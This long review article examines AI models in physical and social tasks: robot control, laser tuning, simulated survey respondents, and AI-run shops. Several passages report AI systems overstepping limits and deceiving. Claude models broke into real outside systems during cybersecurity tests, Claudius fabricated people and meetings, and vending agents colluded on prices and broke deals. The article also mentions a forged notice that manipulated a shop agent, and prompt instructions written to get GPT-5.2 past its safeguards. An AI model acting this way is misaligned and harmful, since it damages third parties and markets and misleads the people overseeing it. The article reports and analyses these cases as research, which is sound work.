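| What changed | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA | LingBot-VA (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
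| Camera position | 14% | 75% | 23% | 41% |
| Background | 81% | 95% | 96% | 53% |
| Wording of the instruction | 59% | 86% | 76% | 86% |
| Robot's starting position | 6% | 78% | 90% | 83% |
| Average of all seven changes | 54% | 86% | 71% | 70% |

The best model here is built on language, which is some evidence against the view that language is the wrong foundation for robots. But comparing one model from each family can't show which approach is better, because closely related models can differ by even more. π0 and π0.5 come from the same company and are 32 points apart, twice the gap between π0.5 and LingBot-VA. The models also differ in their training data. In October, *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) still described the field as lacking a systematic, controlled comparison of ways to combine the two approaches.

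Success rates may also hide differences in how the robots behave. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world-action models often disturbed other objects less on the way to the right one, and that their internal activity contained more information about the future. These findings also come from simulation, and they are correlations, so they don't show that predicting the future caused the robots to disturb other objects less.

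*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) gives the clearest evidence about what a world model adds, because it adds one to a robot's existing vision-language-action model. The existing model proposed eight series of movements, and the world model predicted the result of each and chose one. Success rose from 65 to 77 percent across 16 tasks and did not fall on any of them. The improvement came from what the world model had learned, since an untrained one did worse than none at all. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the trained world model achieved 82 percent of the gain that came from testing every proposal in the simulator.

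With the world model, success on new variants of familiar objects rose from 25 to 49 percent, but success on completely new objects or movements was near zero with or without it. Choosing the best of eight proposals doesn't help if all eight are bad. LeCun often complains that robots can't do a task they haven't trained for, and the world model didn't change that in this experiment.

### What AMI Labs has shown

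LeCun's company has a billion dollars and a plausible method, but it has so far produced only research results. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new papers by researchers associated with LeCun supported the theory behind JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a conference in July that JEPA has structural advantages over models that generate video, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The comparison with Cosmos supports her claim, but it is only one comparison, and JEPA's own developers made it.

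ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, head of world models at AMI Labs, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. AMI Labs and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Rabbat and LeCun both worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, before AMI Labs existed.

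LeCun has worked with researchers at New York University on a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). This addresses a weakness of V-JEPA 2, which stops learning once its training ends. In LeCun and Balestriero's October study, a small model reportedly beat a far larger language model at picturing the world. The small model had good data, according to Cadot. If the result holds up, it is evidence that size can't make up for the wrong data. Researchers would still need to show, on a robot, that a better picture of the world leads to better control.

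JEPA is a promising way to learn how things move using very little robot data, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace language models in a robot that has to follow instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Sending a language model to fetch the butter

In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which a leading language model controlled a robot with hardly any physical skill. The robot was a wheeled base like those in robot vacuum cleaners, with a camera and a laser scanner. Ordinary software drew the map, avoided obstacles and drove the wheels. The language model only had to choose the next action, such as taking a photo, turning 45 degrees, driving to a point on the map or sending a message.

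The robot's job was to deliver butter in a home or office. The researchers also tested five parts of the job separately:

- **Search:** drive to the entrance and find the delivered packages.
- **Infer:** work out which package contains the butter. One paper bag carried a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated".
- **Absence:** notice that the person who ordered the butter has moved, and ask where they are.
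- **Wait:** stay until the person confirms that they have taken the butter.
- **Plan:** reach a distant place in several moves of no more than four metres each.

Each model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
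| Whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Search | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Infer | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Absence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The planning scores overstate how well the models planned. The models kept picking points in a straight line towards the destination, even when there was a wall in the way. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident and ended up close enough to finish. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's score of 60 percent to luck.

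Claude's score of zero on the butter bag task is too harsh. Claude suspected the right bag and turned for a better look, but it turned too far, then too far back, and wrote "I'm lost!" before heading for its charger. Looking again before answering is usually a good habit, but here it required keeping track of which way the robot was facing, which Claude failed to do.

Other mistakes were more dangerous. The models often couldn't tell stairs from a ramp. In one case, a model tried to warn the researchers about some stairs, moved the robot closer to take a picture, and drove it off the edge. Some models tried to use the stairs before the researchers told them that the robot had wheels.

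Training on more video would probably help with stairs, but it's less clear that it would help with the social tasks. Grok 4 announced "Butter delivered at your location!" and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. People didn't always wait long enough either. Language models are trained on many descriptions of deliveries and can surely explain why a courier waits at the door, so Grok 4's mistake looks like another case of failing to apply knowledge it has.

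Extra training for robotics didn't clearly fix these problems. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specially to reason about physical situations, averaged 27 percent, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google didn't disclose whether it built the model on Pro or on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a similar response time. If it used Flash, comparing the model with Pro is not a good test of whether the training helped.

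All these models are from 2025, and models now improve a lot in a year. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen sharply since then, which gives some reason to expect better planning and fewer routes that go straight through walls. It is harder to guess from a puzzle game whether newer models would respond to an empty chair by asking where its owner went.

### Language models that operate laboratory equipment

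Language models have been much more successful with machines that report exact numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard on August 27, 2026. The standard is a common way to connect language models to physical devices such as microscopes and robot arms. Each device gets a small piece of software that translates simple commands, such as "get temperature" or "set temperature", into the device's own code. People can use plain English to add facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The model then receives a file that describes what the device can measure, what it can change and which safety limits apply.

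QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes the most detailed result. QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers held at extremely precise frequencies. A bump or temperature change can knock a laser off its frequency, and it may then settle at the wrong one while appearing stable. An expert used to need 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct frequency, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

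The company gave Claude control of a test system worth about $700,000, within limits set by people. Claude tried recovery methods on the laser, measured the results and improved the methods. It then wrote a program that identifies the kind of disturbance, moves the laser back and confirms the frequency with a separate instrument. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials (99.3 percent) across seven kinds of disturbance, and took between 1 and 14 seconds. It correctly reported failure in the other five. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the project, and the program recovered it every time.

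Claude then adjusted the laser's twelve feedback settings, measuring the noise after each of about 12,500 changes. The laser had been losing its frequency 1.6 times an hour, but afterwards it ran for about 19 hours without losing it. On an independent instrument, Claude's settings matched an experienced specialist's at almost every frequency and removed a source of noise that the specialist's settings had left. A person tuning by eye can't check the whole range of frequencies thousands of times.

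This counts against the idea that a system trained mostly on text and images can't deal precisely with the physical world. But most of what Claude needed to know about this particular laser came from experiments on it, so the result doesn't show that text was enough. Claude was more like the toddler with the spoon than a model watching video, because it could act, see the result within seconds, and try again.

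The laser also suited a language model unusually well because its state is a set of numbers, success has an exact definition, and a failed attempt does no damage. Developers train models on mathematics and programming for much the same reasons. The finished program runs without Claude, just as a physics engine predicts a falling tower without the language model that set it up. QuEra's laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. QuEra and Anthropic both benefit from a favorable account, but the counts of trials and failures are specific enough to take seriously.

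Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight because the model learns about the physical world through text and images. In its example from the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was helping to automate a test that measures protein. The samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude mistook for software bugs. The researchers had to explain that the problem was in the liquid and that changing the code would not remove the bubbles.

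## Simulating survey respondents

People who take the same survey twice often change their answers. Surveys of people are also slow and expensive, so companies and social scientists have begun to question language models instead. They give the model a description of a person and a survey question, and tell it to answer as that person would. Repeating this for a thousand descriptions produces a simulated poll, or "silicon sample". A simulation of one particular person is called a "digital twin".

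### Simulating a thousand people from their interviews

The simplest description of a respondent is a line of demographic facts, such as a white man of 50 who is a conservative and a strong Republican. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a fuller description adds. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their childhood, work, family and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first used GPT-4o for the simulations, and have since redone them with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model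 of 2026.

To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's interview transcript in the prompt and asked Claude 150 of the survey questions. They had removed 27 others because these were nearly the same as questions in the interview.

| Source of the predictions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
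| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts alone, Claude did barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Adding the interview transcripts raised accuracy by nine percentage points. Some of that gain came from looking up answers, since the transcripts explicitly contained the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they contained evidence Claude could reason from, such as that the respondent was a full-time student and so unlikely to have a boss. The interviews could also have been much shorter, because accuracy was still 67.1 percent after the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript.

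The best-known figure from this work is 85 percent, from the original version. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that this is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The same calculation for the new interview simulations gives 69.4/79.5, or 87 percent. Dividing is reasonable, because a model can hardly be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 percent.

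A score of 100 percent would not mean a perfect simulation either, because a model can score higher. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question four times in five, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 80 percent of the time, so it would score 118 percent (80/68).

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

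Park and colleagues changed what the model was told about each person, whereas Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) created *Centaur* by further training the text-only model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments written out in words. The experiments included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, somebody chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and Centaur has to predict the next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did.

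*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes the claim that models such as Centaur can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language", and notes that it has already drawn pointed criticism. The main objection is that Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data not produced by people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers can't show that a system reaches them as people do.

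Binz and colleagues partly answer the criticism by showing a use for Centaur that requires only good predictions. They found choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory did not, and then improved the theory to cover them. They also found that Centaur's internal activity matched brain scans better than Llama's did, but that is weak evidence that Centaur and people share a mechanism. The criticism matters most when conditions change. Like the network that learned Kepler's ellipses but not Newton's force, Centaur may fail in an experiment unlike those in its training data.

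### How better guesses about individuals can misrepresent the group

A model can get better at predicting individual survey answers while getting worse at describing the group. Suppose 70 percent of a group say yes to a question, and the model can't tell which members say no. If it predicts yes for a random 70 percent of them and no for the rest, it matches the group's split but is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it predicts yes for everyone, it is right 70 percent of the time but describes a unanimous group.

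In Park and colleagues' economic games, further training on other participants' choices reduced the typical error of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice every time gave an error of 0.28. But the trained model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

Huang and Lee (2026) found a less obvious conflict in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. They gave three models the sex, age, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. The models predicted how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale. For comparison, Huang and Lee used the same six facts in an ordered logit,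 a standard statistical method which, unlike the language models, had learned from other respondents' answers.

The table compares the predicted answers with the real ones. Distance is the average number of steps along the scale that respondents would have to move for the predicted result to match the real one. Spread is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers, so 1 is ideal.

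| Method | Distance: vaccines safe | Distance: federal oversight | Spread: vaccines safe | Spread: federal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Of the real respondents, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone agreed, while Claude predicted that 34 percent disagreed. All three models almost never chose the neutral answer. Huang and Lee suggest that some people use it to mean "I don't know", whereas the models infer an opinion from every profile. They cite another comparison, in which people chose "not sure" 16 percent of the time and simulated respondents 4 percent.

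The researchers then varied the prompt. They put the person's party first, in the middle or last, and wrote the profile either as casual sentences or as a formal survey record. To measure agreement with individuals, they used weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated)

A perfect match scores 1, and always predicting "yes" scores 0. But kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they are no closer to people's answers, because the expected error grows. If the actual error stays at 0.8 while the expected error rises from 1.25 to 1.6, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.50.

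Kappa rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons, though only seven increases held up after correction for multiple comparisons. A formal prompt that listed the party first produced the clearest gains on federal oversight, 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.13 for Claude. Averaged over the three party positions, formal prompts raised Claude's kappa on that question by 0.046 but also moved its predicted answers 0.036 steps further from the real ones. Claude's squared error also rose slightly, so the higher kappa came from changes in the average and spread of its predictions, not from more accurate predictions.

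That deterioration is small, and most of the clear changes in distance were improvements. The study also used cheaper models than the best available in late 2026 and limited Claude to 16 tokens per answer. But it does show that a researcher who chooses a prompt by checking individual answers also has to check the totals.

### Averages, spread, groups and treatments

Researchers may use a simulated survey to estimate the average answer, the spread of answers, the differences between groups, or the effect of a treatment, such as showing half the respondents a campaign advertisement. Park and colleagues measured all four.

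| Target | Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread | Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Groups | Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Treatment | Size of the effect, relative to the real one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

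Simulated averages can be quite accurate on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Bigger and newer models did not help. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) concluded that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Claude Opus 5.5 had seen only a few examples for the paper's new questions, yet its answers would have matched the real results if about 3 in 100 simulated respondents had answered differently.

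Elections can test models on events that happened after their training. In 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and averages of real polls missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Fourteen races are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the simulations clearly had no advantage. Verasight, which also published the work by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of real people. Park and two co-authors founded a company that sells simulations.

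Most simulations make people too alike. Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found that ChatGPT's answers matched Americans' average feelings about social groups but varied less than real respondents' answers. CogGym found the same problem in 2026, and asking a model for the whole range of answers helped in that study. Any method that chooses the most likely answer for each person reduces variation, which is why even the ordered logit predictions varied too little. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions varied much less than those, even when Huang and Lee drew one answer at random from its repeated runs.

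Models predict the direction of group differences more accurately than their size. In the European study, Opus 5.5 got the direction right 80.9 percent of the time and a specialised model 84.3 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. But simulated conservatives and liberals tend to disagree more than real ones. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) also reports exaggerated differences between groups, as well as some answers that nearly all simulated respondents give.

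Simulations are also less accurate for some groups than others. Pew found larger errors for Republicans and Black adults, and people with uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, are especially hard to simulate. On Huang and Lee's vaccine safety question, Claude was off by an average of 1.62 steps for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. In Park and colleagues' study, using interviews and survey answers reduced the gap in accuracy between the ideological groups that were easiest and hardest to simulate from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered.

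There is much less evidence about people who write little online, because the tests also include few of them. Park and colleagues recruited participants online and interviewed them in English. Only 2.3 percent had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent. Huang and Lee had just 21 such respondents. Their models made larger errors on vaccine safety for less educated people, but 21 respondents are too few to establish how much larger.

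Simulations have done best at predicting treatment effects, at least at ranking them by size. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects in 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Many of these studies appeared after GPT-4's training ended, so it could not have memorised all the results. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. For experiments on behaviour outside surveys, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 cases, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

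The sizes of the effects are much less reliable. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, yet even the best simulations typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. This is partly because simulated answers vary too little, and researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation. If an advertisement raises support by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 1, the effect is 0.2. If simulated people have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same rise becomes an effect of 0.4. But a standard deviation 0.70 times the real one would inflate effects by a factor of only 1.4, so unless simulated answers varied far less than that in the experiments, the simulated people must also have reacted too strongly.

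Such errors would mislead anyone using a simulation to plan a real experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per group. A researcher who expected an effect 4.9 times as large would recruit fewer than 20 per group and probably miss the real effect. A simulation can predict ordinary survey answers well and still get experimental effects wrong. Digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a dataset on over 2,000 people, answered 72 percent of new questions correctly but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested (*Funhouse Mirrors*). This result supports the claim in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

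### Working out what somebody else believes

Answering as another person may also require keeping track of that person's false beliefs. Psychologists test this in children with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has read the label but can't see inside, and the child must say what Sam expects to find. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, counting a task as solved only if the model also answered several control versions correctly. Tomer Ullman of Harvard objected that models fail when the stories are changed in trivial ways. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Newer models very probably pass that version, but it has been on the internet since 2023, so passing it no longer shows much. The general objection still matters, because rewording caused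 many models to make mistakes in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Even a model that passed every rewording would have an easier task than simulating a survey respondent, since the story contains everything needed to work out what Sam believes.

### Where the errors come from and what real answers repair

Much of the error about individuals comes from missing information. With only demographic facts, Qwen3.5-27B reached 62.2 percent even after Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. With interviews and survey answers, it reached 69.0 percent before this training and 75.2 percent after it. Age, sex and party poorly predict how a particular person will answer, and more training text or a larger model won't change that.

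The large errors on new and obscure questions suggest that the models had too little text to learn from, since people write a lot about presidents but very little about most topics in polls. This shortage may also explain why bigger models didn't help Morris and colleagues.

Prompt wording affects accuracy, but no single wording improves every model's predictions. Huang and Lee found that describing income as a bracket instead of an exact figure moved GPT-5.4-mini's predictions on vaccine safety further from the real answers and Claude's closer. Some of the predicted distributions also changed when they reran the same prompts one or two months later.

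Later training is a plausible cause of these errors, but the evidence is indirect. Such training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes adding instructions to get GPT-5.2 past safeguards against generating attitudes for minority groups. Park and colleagues found that the range of answers narrowed little in GPT-4o's demographic simulations but a good deal in Claude Opus 5.5's, so learning from text doesn't make narrow answers inevitable. But a general preference for scientifically correct answers can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini made every simulated respondent trust vaccines while Claude invented sceptics. Huang and Lee say their design can't show which training choices caused the errors. Comparing the same model before and after later training, on the same respondents, would be a much better test.

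Adding people's interviews and survey answers to demographic simulations closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between the simulations and real people, across eight kinds of distortion that include the four in the table. Training Qwen on other participants' data as well raised this to 69.3 percent. Neither method helped with the economic games. With interviews and survey answers, simulated people still stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, and after training they were too generous.

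The language model's general knowledge is still useful for predicting answers. Claude got 72.8 percent right without seeing any other participants' answers to the same questions, while a conventional statistical program that had learned from a thousand participants' answers to those questions got 72.6 percent.

Interviews are costly, though. In this study, the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments cost $60 per participant. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated answers as unreliable replacements for real ones and mainly covers other ways to use a model's predictions. One option is to correct them with a small real survey. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of 10,000 people support a new tax. Researchers ask 500 of those people, chosen at random, and 50 percent say yes, but the model had predicted 58 percent for that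 group. Subtracting the eight-point error from 60 percent gives a corrected estimate of 52 percent for all 10,000. However, the 500 may include only three or four Black Republicans, far too few to correct the model's predictions about them.

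## Running a shop and doing office work

Customers can gain by misleading a shopkeeper, who may lower the price if they believe the story, whereas people who answer a survey seldom gain anything by misleading a model that tries to predict their answers. A shopkeeper also has to remember last week's decisions and know what a sensible person in the job would take for granted, not all of which is written down. In spring 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

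### How Claudius lost money

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

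Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items. But it lost money, most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Other employees then wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many and sold them for less than it had paid.

It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

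Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

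These failures had different causes. The table gives only the most likely main cause of each, because nobody removed one cause at a time to see which failures disappeared.

| Failure | Most likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented payment account | Missing knowledge | Claudius stated a guess as fact, as models often do when they lack a detail |
| Cubes sold below cost | Lack of tools | It quoted prices without research, and its records did not always show what it had paid |
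| Discounts and gifts | Trained wish to please | It gave way to almost anyone who asked |
| Discounts that came back | Poor memory | It had agreed to end them a few days earlier |
| Irn-Bru and Coke Zero | None of these | It had the information and did not act on it |

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That is plausible, because people who compare two answers will usually prefer the more obliging one, whereas a shopkeeper often has to say no. But a wish to please can't explain why Claudius didn't accept the $100 for the Irn-Bru, since accepting would have pleased the customer too. Claudius could say exactly what was wrong with its staff discount. In several of these cases it could describe the situation well enough but still acted badly, so testing what the model knew would not have revealed the problem.

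### Mistaking fiction for reality, and the reverse

On March 31, 2025, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television show The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

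Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it worked out that the date was April 1. Its notes describe a meeting that never took place, in which security staff said somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave its puzzled customers this explanation and went back to selling snacks.

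Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and none of the four causes explains it well. The setup was partly misleading, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack. Poor memory may have contributed, because the episode came after weeks of continuous work. The first mistake may also have led to the later ones. Once Sarah was in the record, a shopkeeper with a body and a blazer may have been a natural continuation, because nearly every shopkeeper in the training text has a body.

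Models have also made the opposite mistake and treated real surroundings as a test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The false instruction explains why the models first believed they were in a simulation, but not why they kept believing it despite the evidence. Even a model that was fairly sure it was in a simulation had good reason to stop and check, because if it was wrong, its actions would harm somebody.

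### New tools, a checklist and a manager

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock records now always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's second account, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London.

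One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. A record of costs and a checklist are much simpler than a physics engine, but like one, they supply exact figures that the language model would otherwise guess or forget.

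The second phase can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and procedures changed as well. Anthropic also notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

The shop also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash.

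Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Before Anthropic wrote firmer instructions, the two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. One message gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80, so the message fails the consistency test for fidelity by $63.55. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and hats was more successful, probably because its job was clearly different.

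By this stage Claudius dealt quite reliably with customers who just wanted to buy something, but it still did badly with people who tried to trick it or proposed something unusual. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. If the price had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans futures contracts in onions, and Cash cancelled the plan.

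The model had probably read about the onion ban, which is a favourite piece of trivia. If so, it failed to recognise where the law applied, just as general models failed to recognise where Newton's law applied. The other failures had more to do with who was allowed to decide what. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. During a vote on a name for the new manager, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for this, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir was the new chief executive.

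Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to outwit the system in their newsroom. An official-looking forged notice said that the board had suspended Cash's powers. Cash discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

A person can check such a story by walking down the corridor, and usually knows which colleagues like practical jokes. Claudius had only the messages, some of which people had written to deceive it. Better tools for checking identities and permissions would help. Anthropic puts more weight on training, which it thinks led the models to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, developers would have to change what they reward, because training on more text about shops would do little.

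### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, in which different models face the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, with daily fees, late deliveries and suppliers that try to exploit the agent. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000, far more than the leading models of late 2025 made.

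In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same busy street and could email one another under false names. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the $62,000, because rivals take customers and push prices down. The models began to coordinate their prices, which is illegal for real competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

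So a model can do more than give in to whoever writes to it. Sol's conduct looks more like bluffing than trying to please, though a simulation can't show whether the same model would have held out against Anthropic's employees. Simulations also contain only situations their designers thought of, and designers would be unlikely to think of a request for onion futures.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to models in February 2026. The models failed all of them. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index of general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,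 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

An October round with slightly older models shows that standard and the errors in more detail. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

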